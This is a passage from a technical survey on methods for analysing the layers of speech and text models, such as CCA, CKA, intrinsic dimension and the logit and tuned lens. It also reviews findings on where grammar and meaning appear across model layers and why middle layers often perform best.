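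Suppose a second layer keeps the number coordinate but replaces the voice coordinate with an unrelated one that is +10 for a noisy room and −10 for a quiet one. The first canonical correlation between the two layers is 1, because both contain number, and the second is 0. Their mean is 0.5, and would stay 0.5 if the number coordinate were a thousand times smaller. CCA ignores scale, and a score of 1 means each set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other, as *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) explains.

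Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, object that the plain mean treats every direction as equally important. They found that many directions keep changing after a network's performance has settled, which suggests that these directions are noise. Their projection-weighted variant (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer:

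$$\text{PWCCA} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle| .$$

Here $z_j$ lists the values of coordinate *j* for all items, $h_i$ lists the values of the *i*-th weighted sum, scaled to length one, and the weights α add up to one. In the example, voice gets a weight of 10/11 and number gets 1/11, so the similarity of the two layers drops from 0.5 to 0.09. This weighting is reasonable if small coordinates are noise, but here the small coordinate is the only one the layers share.

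The score measures different things depending on which second set of vectors a layer is compared with. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0 with several such sets. Comparison with layer 0 of the same model shows how far a later layer has moved away from the input. Comparison with spectrogram features, like those Whisper takes as input, shows how much of the local sound remains. For whole words, the researchers averaged the frames of each word and compared the result with two kinds of existing word vectors: vectors trained so that written words lie close to their recordings, which mostly reflect pronunciation, and GloVe vectors, which are trained on text alone and reflect meaning. The PWCCA score depends on which of the two sets supplies the weights, so they computed it both ways and averaged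 the results.

Vectors learned from text mix grammar with meaning. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by using vectors of word statistics. One vector has 45 coordinates, each giving the share of a word's occurrences that carry a particular part-of-speech tag. For *light*, these include 0.52 for noun and 0.41 for adjective. Another has 41 coordinates for broad classes of meaning. CCA can use these graded values directly, whereas an ordinary classifier needs discrete labels. However, a word has the same vectors wherever it occurs, so a high CCA score shows that a layer reflects the word's usual grammar, but not whether the layer distinguishes the noun *livre* from the verb in *il livre*.

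CCA also works with categories if each label is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In this form it is similar to a linear probe. It solves for its weights in one step, but it still fits them to labels and can overfit. In the extreme case, a layer has at least as many independent coordinates as there are items. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that any measure that ignores invertible linear transformations gives all such layers the same score.

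In *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) used about 7,000 segments of speech per analysis and split them into ten parts. They fitted the projections on eight parts, tuned the regularisation on the ninth and measured the correlation on the tenth. Across ten combinations of model and task, layers that correlated well with word labels tended to do well on the task, with a mean rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation with task performance was only 0.66 for the weights learned over a mixture of layers, the kind used to calculate Tenney's centre of gravity. All the tasks involved recognising or understanding speech, so the agreement may not extend to properties of the speaker.

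### Clusters and cosines

Mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another, is easy to calculate for discrete variables but not for hidden states, so researchers first sort the states into clusters. The usual method, k-means, places *k* centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats until little changes. With *C* for the cluster and *Y* for the phone (speech sound) or word, Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, compute

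$$I(C;Y)=\sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\,\log\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)} .$$

Take four nouns from the example, one for each combination of voice and number. With two clusters, k-means separates the high voices from the low ones, because that distance is ten times larger. Each cluster then contains one singular and one plural. Every joint probability is 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so all the logarithms are zero and the clusters reveal 0 bits about number. They reveal 1 bit about the voice, the maximum for two equally common labels. If one cluster instead held both plurals and one singular, and the other held the remaining singular, the clusters would reveal

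$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac43+\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac23+\tfrac14\log_2 2\approx 0.31 \text{ bits}$$

about number. A score of zero can therefore occur at a layer where a probe would be right every time.

Using too many clusters causes the opposite error. With four clusters, each noun has its own, and the score is 1 bit for number, for voice and for any other label that splits the nouns into two pairs. In the wav2vec 2.0 study, Pasad and colleagues used 500 clusters for phones and 5,000 for words. They found the cluster centres on training data, then assigned about 6,900 new word segments to them, fewer than two per cluster on average. Random vectors would probably also score well here, so the shape of the curve over layers is more trustworthy than its height. The maximum score also depends on the labels, and was 3.6 for 39 phones and 6.2 for 500 words, using natural logarithms.

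Word discrimination is a more direct test of whether a layer groups recordings of the same word. Researchers average the frames of each recording and compute the cosine similarity of each pair,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

and they predict "same word" if it exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of these predictions that are right, and recall is the share of all matching pairs that they find. Average precision summarises the trade-off between the two over every possible threshold. On 2.9 million pairs of segments, this score followed the clustered mutual information closely from layer to layer.

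In the two-coordinate example, a singular and a plural in the same voice have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while two plurals in different voices have a similarity of −0.98. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, warn more generally that irrelevant dimensions can obscure information that a few dimensions represent well. A better comparison can recover some of that information. Word discrimination became nearly perfect when Pasad and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the frames, but this requires the training that the cosine method avoids.

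A high score is ambiguous too, because a layer that only encodes sounds can tell most words apart. To test for this, Huo and Dunbar estimated the average effect of each phoneme (a distinctive speech sound) on a frame and subtracted it. At layer 9 of HuBERT, this cut a linear probe's accuracy on phonemes from 86% to 28%. Always guessing the most common phoneme would give about 12%. Linear probes could still identify many words in the later layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, even after they removed sequences of three phonemes. Those layers must therefore contain information about the word beyond the sounds at that moment, although it could be about a longer stretch of sound rather than meaning.

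### The shape of a layer

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, does not match up coordinates at all. It makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of items in one layer, makes another for the second layer, and compares the tables. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. If *X* and *Y* have one row per item and each column averages zero, the linear version is

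$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a layer or enlarging all of it equally has no effect.

CKA depends even more on large coordinates than PWCCA does, and gives 0.0001 for the two example layers. Its value between the first layer and the singular and plural labels is only 0.01, although CCA would give 1. Kornblith and colleagues consider this sensitivity to scale an advantage, because separately trained networks tend to share their large directions. They trained ten image networks from different random starts and used each measure to match layers between them. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA and 11.1% with PWCCA. On transformers, however, all the measures did clearly better than chance,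 so the case for CKA is weaker there. A low CKA between two layers means that the arrangement of items has changed a great deal, but it doesn't identify which property caused the change.

Matrix entropy describes a single layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use it to study why middle layers often work better than the last one for other tasks. Let *Z* hold one hidden state per row, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which measure how much the states extend along each principal direction. In its most common form, the entropy is

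$$S_1(Z)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

In the example, the shares are 100/101 for the voice and 1/101 for number. The entropy is 0.06, and since e^0.06 is about 1.06, the layer behaves almost as if it had a single direction. If the number coordinate grew to ±10, the entropy would rise to log 2, which corresponds to two equal directions. It would rise just as much if background noise grew instead. If the rows of *Z* are the tokens of one prompt, the entropy shows how varied those tokens are. If each row is the average vector for one prompt, it shows how widely the model spreads different prompts.

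A set of hidden states can spread in many directions and still follow a simple pattern, such as a curved sheet. Intrinsic dimension is meant to capture this. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) defines it as the smallest number of coordinates that specifies a point with approximately no loss, which is two for the sheet. A popular estimator needs only the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ from each of *n* states to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

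$$\hat{k}=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

In a space with many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than its nearest. Dividing 1 by the average log of the ratio between these two distances gives an estimate of the number of dimensions, so an average of 0.5 gives an estimate of 2, and an average of 0.05 gives 20.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimated intrinsic dimension rises towards the middle layers in all six models it tested, and other studies report similar curves. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show the true dimension. If a layer can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, it cannot raise the dimension of its input. In text models, there are only countably many finite token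 sequences, so their representations form a countable set, which has dimension zero at every layer.

The estimates rise because hidden states move apart in the early layers. The distances to near and slightly farther neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratio approaches one. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the curves closely resemble those of matrix entropy. They suggest that both measures reflect how evenly a layer spreads its variance over directions, so an estimate of 20 does not mean that a layer encodes 20 properties.

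Jiang and colleagues argue against merging such measures into a single score. One of their measures tracks how far a layer's main directions rotate, and another how many nearest neighbours each item keeps from one layer to the next. A third measures how closely a layer's grouping of items resembles the final layer's. The total rotation from first to last layer best predicted how well embedding models did on a benchmark. Only resemblance to the final layer beat random choice for selecting which 15% or 20% of layers to delete.

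### Reading a layer with the model's own output

A text decoder normalises its last hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}(h^\ell)\,W_U .$$

Because each block adds to a running sum, this leaves out what the later blocks would have added. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to the blogger nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020.

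A researcher could use the lens to see at which layer plural nouns such as *livres* become more probable than singular ones after *Elle a perdu les*. Comparing *il* with *elle* after the sentence about the architect would show at which layer a gender stereotype enters the prediction. Neither test needs labelled data. However, the lens only shows information that affects the next token, so it could miss the gender of *elle* at *les* if a decoder encodes it there only for later use. The lens also does not work on wav2vec 2.0 before fine-tuning, because the model has no output vocabulary yet.

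Early layers are easy to misread because the output matrix was trained only on the last layer's hidden states. Later blocks may add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, and early hidden states without that vector are unlike the matrix's training input. A few coordinates with very large variance may also appear at some layers and not others. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token. If the lens gives *les* at an early layer when the input token is *les*, this would therefore not be evidence that the model predicts a repetition.

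The lens's readings can be biased even when they look plausible. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens so strongly that its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix and a learned offset for each layer:

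$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h^\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^\ell+b_\ell).$$

The offset $b_\ell$ approximates what later blocks add on average, and $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Both are trained on ordinary text to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This training uses no labels for number or gender, so it does little to make the lens learn a property that doesn't affect the model's own predictions. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the directions that mattered most to the lens tended to change the model's output more than removing other directions did.

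Tuned lens readings from early layers are still hard to interpret. When a hidden state contains little useful information, the lens's safest prediction is the average output, which favours common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that over 75% of the lens's top tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early choices. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses, but the lens could produce the same readings if the model had not yet made any prediction.

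Their evidence is stronger for deeper layers. They copied hidden states from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice task. When they did this at layers up to a certain depth, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but at deeper layers it answered "positive" or "negative". The change happened close to the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid answers highest.

### Which numbers can be compared

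The table applies only when every comparison uses the same items and the same way of averaging tokens or frames. Even then, curves for different properties often have different scales, so comparing where they peak is safer than comparing how high they are.

| Method | What it needs | What the number means | Across layers? | Across models? | Across properties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA and PWCCA | A second vector for each item, and many more items than coordinates | Average correlation between matched directions, from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes, with held-out data | Only the position of peaks |
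| Clustered mutual information | A label for each segment | How much the cluster reveals about the label | Yes, with the same number of clusters | Yes, with the same number of clusters | Only the position of peaks, since the maximum depends on the labels |
| Word discrimination | Recordings with known word boundaries | How well cosine similarity separates matching from different words | Yes | Yes | Applies to words only |
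| CKA | A second layer or set of vectors | Agreement between two tables of similarities, from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No, properties in small coordinates score low |
| Matrix entropy | Hidden states only | How evenly the states spread over directions | Yes | With caution, since the maximum depends on width and number of items | Names no property |
| Intrinsic dimension | Hidden states only | How similar the distances to near neighbours are, not the true dimension | Only as a geometric pattern | Only as a geometric pattern | Names no property |
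| Logit lens | The model's output matrix | Next-token probabilities if the later blocks added nothing | Unreliable in early layers | Unreliable, since some models defeat it | Only if the properties affect the next token |
| Tuned lens | The output matrix and unlabelled text for training | Best estimate of the final prediction from this layer | Yes, with caution in early layers | Yes, if they share a vocabulary | Only if the properties affect the next token |

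## Where do grammar and meaning appear in text models?

Before neural networks, programs that analysed text often worked as a pipeline. One component labelled the parts of speech, the next used those labels to parse the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom, and matched pronouns with the people they stood for. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues reported a similar order in BERT, although nobody had built it in. Probes could detect information about the early steps in lower layers than information about the later steps. Most of these measurements have held up, but not the conclusion many researchers drew from them, that language models process grammar first and meaning afterwards.

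### Eight tasks in BERT

Tenney and colleagues trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer BERT-large. A sentence from their analysis, *he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits*, illustrates most of them ("smoked" is slang for "beat easily"). Three tasks concern grammar. Part-of-speech tagging labels *smoked* as a past-tense verb, constituent labelling identifies *in the playoffs* as a prepositional phrase, and dependency labelling identifies *toronto* as the object of *smoked*. Entity recognition identifies what kind of thing a name refers to, here a city or a team. Semantic role labelling identifies the part each phrase plays in the event, such as *toronto* as the target of the action. Coreference resolution determines whether *he* is the same person as someone mentioned elsewhere. Semantic proto-role labelling splits a role into finer properties, such as whether the participant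 acted on purpose. Relation classification identifies how two nouns are connected, for example as cause and effect.

The tasks ranked by expected layer roughly in the order of the old pipeline, with part-of-speech tagging first, then parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. The probes for grammar put most of their mixing weight on a few layers, while the probes for meaning spread it over much of the network.

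Individual sentences did not always follow the pipeline order, in which entity recognition, the lower-level task, comes before semantic roles. Tenney and colleagues recorded what the probes predicted at each layer of the 12-layer BERT-base. In one example, the role probe had identified *toronto* as the target of the action by layers 2–3, while the entity probe first labelled it a place and switched to an organisation only in layers 3–7. Tenney and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT can revise low-level decisions using high-level information. That is plausible, since a player beats a team and not a city. But each probe learned its task separately, and the timing alone cannot show that the role caused the revision. Attention may simply have added information from *playoffs* and *hits* by then.

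In a second sentence, the labels changed in the textbook order. The sentence begins *china today blacked out a cnn interview*, where *China Today* seems to be the name of a broadcaster. The part-of-speech label changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3–5, and the entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4–5. The role probe began to label the phrase as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6–9.

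De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the order holds outside English. They probed the Dutch model BERTje and a multilingual BERT pretrained on 104 languages, using Dutch data for four of the tasks. The order was roughly the same, and the weights for parts of speech and dependencies were similar on Wikipedia articles and news. Most of the weight fell around layers 5 to 9 of 12. The multilingual model always peaked earlier than BERTje, perhaps because its large shared vocabulary forces it to start turning general representations back into particular word pieces sooner.

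Some of these curves show very small differences in score. Entity scores ranged from 97.9% to 99.1%, a spread of only 1.2 points. Coreference scores varied more, from 63.0% to 72.9%.

De Vries and colleagues also trained a part-of-speech probe on each of the 13 layers of both models. All 26 probes tagged the same 85% of the test words correctly, so any difference between layers came from the other 1,720 words. For closed classes such as determiners and pronouns, accuracy rose until about layer 6 and then mostly stayed level. Accuracy on verbs kept improving after accuracy on nouns had stopped, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. BERTje's probes tagged the adjective *Duitstalig* ("German-language") as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but correctly in earlier and later layers. The best layer for part-of-speech tagging thus depends on which words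 are in the test.

### How much of the pipeline holds up?

The tasks also differ in context length, the distance between the first and last word that a prediction involves. A name is usually short, while a verb and its object may be ten words apart. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, found that the expected layer in BERT-base for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations rose as the test included examples with longer contexts.

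This can reverse a ranking. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, while entities have 4 and 7. Dependencies come first at either length. But if the dependency test contains only long links and the entity test only short names, entities appear to come first, at 4 against 6. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in real data. Dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range of lengths, but the higher one when links of at least nine words were compared with names of three to five words. By varying the mix of lengths, they could put seven tasks into 196 of the 5,040 possible orders. They had already reproduced Tenney's results, so they dispute how those results were interpreted.

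An average can also mislead by pointing to a layer that matters no more than any other. If a task gained equally from all 24 layers, for example, its expected layer would be 12.5. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, argue that this is roughly the case for the three most semantic tasks. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (0.93), but so did a measure of how unevenly the gains were spread (−0.87), which does not depend on where they lie. The centre of gravity correlated only weakly with the order (0.32). Harder tasks also tended to have more evenly spread gains, so the pipeline order may partly be an order of difficulty.

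Niu and colleagues then compared the tasks without averaging layer numbers. Using the bar charts that Tenney and colleagues had published, they ranked the 24 layers for each task by how much each layer added to the score. They measured the trend with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if every layer adds less than the one before it, 0 if there is no trend, and −1 if every layer adds more. A task that depends on deep layers should get a low value.

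| Task | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

Parts of speech and relations are at opposite ends, as expected from the pipeline, but coreference has moved up to a position between the two kinds of parsing. All eight values are positive, so the gains tend to shrink with depth even for the semantic tasks. The largest gain was in the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of them.

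Niu and colleagues' own probe, GridLoc, also takes into account the position of tokens in the sentence. Within each layer of BERT-base, a small recurrent network gives every token a weight, and the probe adds up the weighted token vectors. A second set of weights combines the resulting layer vectors into one, which a classifier uses to predict the label. GridLoc computes new mixing weights for each sentence, whereas Tenney's are the same for all sentences. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc with 20 random seeds for 30 rounds each, which gave 600 results per task.

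They used ten tasks from a standard collection that groups them into surface, syntactic and semantic. The surface tasks, such as predicting sentence length, drew mainly on lower layers. The correlation between a task's best layer and the expected order of the three groups was 0.503. Without the surface tasks it fell to 0.134, so depth barely separated the syntactic tasks from the semantic ones. The same thing happened when Niu and colleagues re-analysed scores that Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah had published in 2019 in support of the pipeline. There the correlation dropped from 0.596 to 0.269. (The labels are partly to blame. The "semantic" group includes tense and the number of the subject and object, which a reviewer called grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed. The result is therefore weaker evidence about coreference, which was not among the ten tasks.)

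The layer with the highest weight also changed from sentence to sentence and from run to run. In a task that tested whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers with one random seed and 0.78 with another. In one run, the weights settled only after about 15 rounds of training.

The token positions the probe relied on varied less. At nearly every layer, it concentrated on the verb or its ending for tense and on the subject noun for subject number. Some of this stability is expected, because an ending like *-ed* shows the tense before any block has run. The exception was parse tree depth, for which the probe drew on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and on nouns at layer 7.3. Both are parts of speech, so the pipeline does not explain why their layers are so far apart.

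In BERT, surface properties tend to be easiest to read in the lower layers. On ordinary test data, probes also tend to need fewer layers for parts of speech than for coreference, probably in part because coreference connects words that are further apart. These findings support part of the pipeline claim, but not the idea that BERT has one region for grammar and a higher one for meaning, and works through them in turn. The semantic tasks have no clear region, and the order of tasks depends on the test sentences.

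Even this tendency may differ in models closely related to BERT. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found that ELECTRA, which learns to spot replaced words, holds linguistic information in deeper layers than BERT, while XLNet, which predicts words in shuffled order, concentrates it in earlier ones. It also reports that mixing weights can mislead when some layers have longer vectors than others, because a layer with long vectors can contribute a lot even with a small weight.

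### What the literature as a whole reports

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 on syntax in transformer language models. Of the probing studies, 56 reported where syntax was easiest to read, most often naming the middle layers. They typically described syntax as stronger in those layers rather than confined to them. Graichen and colleagues add that what counts as "middle" or "upper" varies between studies.

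Among 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues caution that this share may be inflated, because researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. About 125 studies were positive and 22 were mixed or negative, so more than 100 unsuccessful studies would have to be missing to bring the success rate down to one half. Publication bias on that scale seems unlikely. The bigger weakness is that success can be easy to achieve, since a probe for parts of speech does well even on layer 0. The success rate also hardly differed between grammatical phenomena, although the models handled some of them much better than others.

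Publication bias could affect the finding about middle layers in another way. A study that finds a nearly flat curve has no best layer to report, so it may be missing from the count of 56. A preference for positive results doesn't obviously favor peaks in the middle over peaks near the top, so the literature could be right about where peaks tend to lie and still exaggerate how pronounced they are.

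Many of the studies also test the same languages and models. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. Only 13% of the studies compare encoders like BERT with decoders. Much of the agreement on middle layers thus comes from repeated measurements of the same few models, and is weaker evidence of how decoders process languages other than English, such as Turkish.

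### Phrases before clauses

Different parts of syntax could appear at different layers. In *The film received positive reviews from critics*, some links are within phrases, such as those between *the* and *film* and between *positive* and *reviews*. Other links connect *film*, *reviews* and *from* to the main verb, *received*, and hold the clause together. A model could build the phrases first (bottom-up), the clause first (top-down), or both at once.

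To decide between these possibilities, Someya and colleagues used derivational probing, which calculates an expected layer for each kind of link. They took 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and probed BERT-base and BERT-large with five random seeds. In both models and for all four sentence patterns, the links to the main verb had the highest expected layer, which supports the bottom-up account.

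However, this result has the same problem that Slobodkin and colleagues identified. In the example, the words linked inside each phrase are next to each other, whereas *received* is two words from *reviews* and three from *from*. Diego-Simón and colleagues showed that syntax probes tend to miss links between distant words. BERT may therefore assemble phrases before clauses, or its probes may simply detect short links in earlier layers than long ones. Comparing phrase links and clause links of equal length would help distinguish the two explanations.

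Someya and colleagues also looked at sentences such as *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes*, in which a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb. They report that the clause formed at different layers depending on whether BERT ranked the correct or the wrong verb form higher, and they suggest that there is a best time for it to form. But BERT-base got 984 of 1,000 sentences right, so the comparison for that model includes only 16 errors.

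### Newer models

Most large language models are now decoders, and the results for them fit the pipeline less well. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues in which grammatical features were spread throughout GPT-2 and varied with sentence complexity. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that looked for information about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. In the 32-layer Llama 2, this information peaked around layers 6–8, at a relative depth of about 0.2. If word sense counts as meaning, some meaning appears before the middle layers where most studies find syntax.

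The meaning of a whole sentence may take more layers to appear. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied sentence meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as *We must carefully observe the rules* and *We can barely see the stars*. They also paired the first sentence of each pair with a paraphrase, such as *The rules must be followed with care*.

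To compare the two sides of such pairs, they find each sentence's nearest neighbour on one side and check how near the partners of these two sentences are on the other side. If $\bar r$ is the average rank of the partners, taken in both directions, and *N* is the number of pairs, the similarity is

$$1-\frac{2\bar r}{N}.$$

For unrelated sets, the average rank is about *N*/2 and the similarity is zero. With 2,000 pairs, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300.

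When the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, sentences with matching grammar had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central layers, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Grammar therefore remains readable even after meaning becomes readable. The smaller Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B gave qualitatively similar results.

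The high score for grammar in the first layers is partly due to the test sentences. *We must carefully observe the rules* and *We can barely see the stars* have the same kind of word in every position and share *we* and *the*. Two such sentences can resemble each other before the model has connected any words, whereas paraphrases use different words in a different order. Averaging the token vectors, which blurs their order, raised the similarity for meaning and lowered it for grammar, though the similarity for grammar stayed above 0.4.

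Acevedo and colleagues also tried to remove each kind of information. The average vector *S* of many sentences with the same grammar should keep what they share, while their different meanings cancel out. Subtracting the part of a sentence vector *X* that points along *S*,

$$X' = X-\frac{X\cdot S}{\lVert S\rVert^2}\,S,$$

should then remove much of the grammar. For meaning, they averaged translations of the sentence into six languages. In both cases, the matching similarity fell considerably. As a control, they removed the average for a different, randomly chosen grammatical pattern. This generally did less damage, but with the joined vectors it had a strong effect in the middle layers, which Acevedo and colleagues leave unexplained. The removal there may not be specific to the grammar of the sentence in question.

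Removing the meaning average barely changed the similarity for grammar, but removing the grammar average affected meaning more strongly. The two kinds of information are therefore only partly separable. The asymmetry may arise because a sentence's meaning depends on its grammar. For example, *the dog chases the cat* and *the cat chases the dog* differ only in who is the subject.

Such pairs also show that a model's representation of a sentence can reflect its words more than its meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests this with groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes the meaning. For *the dog chases the cat*, the paraphrase could be *the cat is fleeing from the dog* and the distractor *the cat chases the dog*. A layer passes if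 its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to that of the distractor.

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every depth, though fewer in the upper layers. The versions trained to follow instructions behaved much like the originals up to about the middle layers and improved faster after that. Even models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning often failed when the distractor changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom, though they were almost perfect when it named a different person or thing.

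A separate linear probe tested whether each input token could be recovered from its own hidden state. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell towards the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the output, so word identity doesn't fade steadily as meaning becomes more prominent. The middle dip coincided with the layers where shared words caused the most errors. These results are compatible because the probe has to identify the exact token, whereas the distance between two sentences can be small because their words leave similar traces, even if those traces no longer identify each word.

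Meaning was weak in the same region. At a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6, scores on several standard tests of sentence meaning stagnated or fell before recovering, though clustering and reranking tests showed no such dip. This appears to conflict with the finding of Acevedo and colleagues that paraphrases are most alike in the central layers. Differences between the tasks probably explain this better than differences between the models, since both teams tested a Gemma 3 model. Acevedo and colleagues compare a paraphrase with unrelated sentences, so a rough sense of the topic is enough to place it near the original. Rizwan and colleagues compare it with a near-copy that has a different meaning, so knowing the topic doesn't help. The central layers could hold the gist of a sentence without separating it from a similar sentence that means something else.

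Probe accuracy can also follow opposite trends across the layers of two decoders of about the same size. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell idiomatic sentences such as *bite the bullet* from conventional ones such as *the dog is outside*. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose steeply up to the middle layers and then levelled off, peaking at 97.5% between layers 12 and 16. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at layer 0, at 85%, and fell to near chance by the final layer.

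The contrast rests on 40 sentences, so one sentence changes the accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemma's best score cannot reflect an understanding of idioms, because it comes from layer 0, which contains no context. The probe must have relied on the words themselves, and *bullet* may be enough to identify an idiom. Llama's later layers may contain more than information about individual words, but the experiment has no control for vocabulary, such as sentences that use the same words literally.

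Gemma's decline may also be due to the choice of coordinates. Bollepally and colleagues gave the probe 15 of the more than a thousand coordinates in each layer, choosing those that contributed most to the overall variation between sentences. These may not be the ones that distinguish idioms. On the chosen coordinates, the distance between the average idiomatic and the average conventional sentence generally grew with depth. It was largest at layer 25, just before the final output layer, even though the probe was doing worse by then. The sentences within each group could have spread out even more than the groups moved apart, or the difference could have shifted to coordinates that the probe never received.

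## Why are the middle layers often the most informative?

The experiments on grammar and meaning followed one property at a time through the layers, but researchers can also test which layer is most useful overall. Most applications use the last one, on the assumption that it holds the most refined version of the text. Skean and colleagues tested this assumption on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), such as sorting customer requests by intent, grouping articles by topic and rating how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. Average gains ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

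*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) had already reported scores for three models, Pythia, Mamba and LLM2Vec. Pythia is a text decoder, and the version tested has 24 blocks. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running state instead of through attention. LLM2Vec is a Llama 3 decoder that other researchers retrained to produce text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text.

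| Model | Average score, last layer | Average score, best layer | Tasks in which the last layer was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia 410M has 25 layers, counting layer 0. If their scores differed only by chance, some other layer would still outscore the last one in 24 out of 25 tasks, or 96%. Choosing the best layer by its test score also exaggerates its lead. The curve of average scores over all 32 tasks also peaks before the last layer, and it is more convincing because averaging mostly cancels out chance differences on single tasks.

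### Do the middle layers discard noise?

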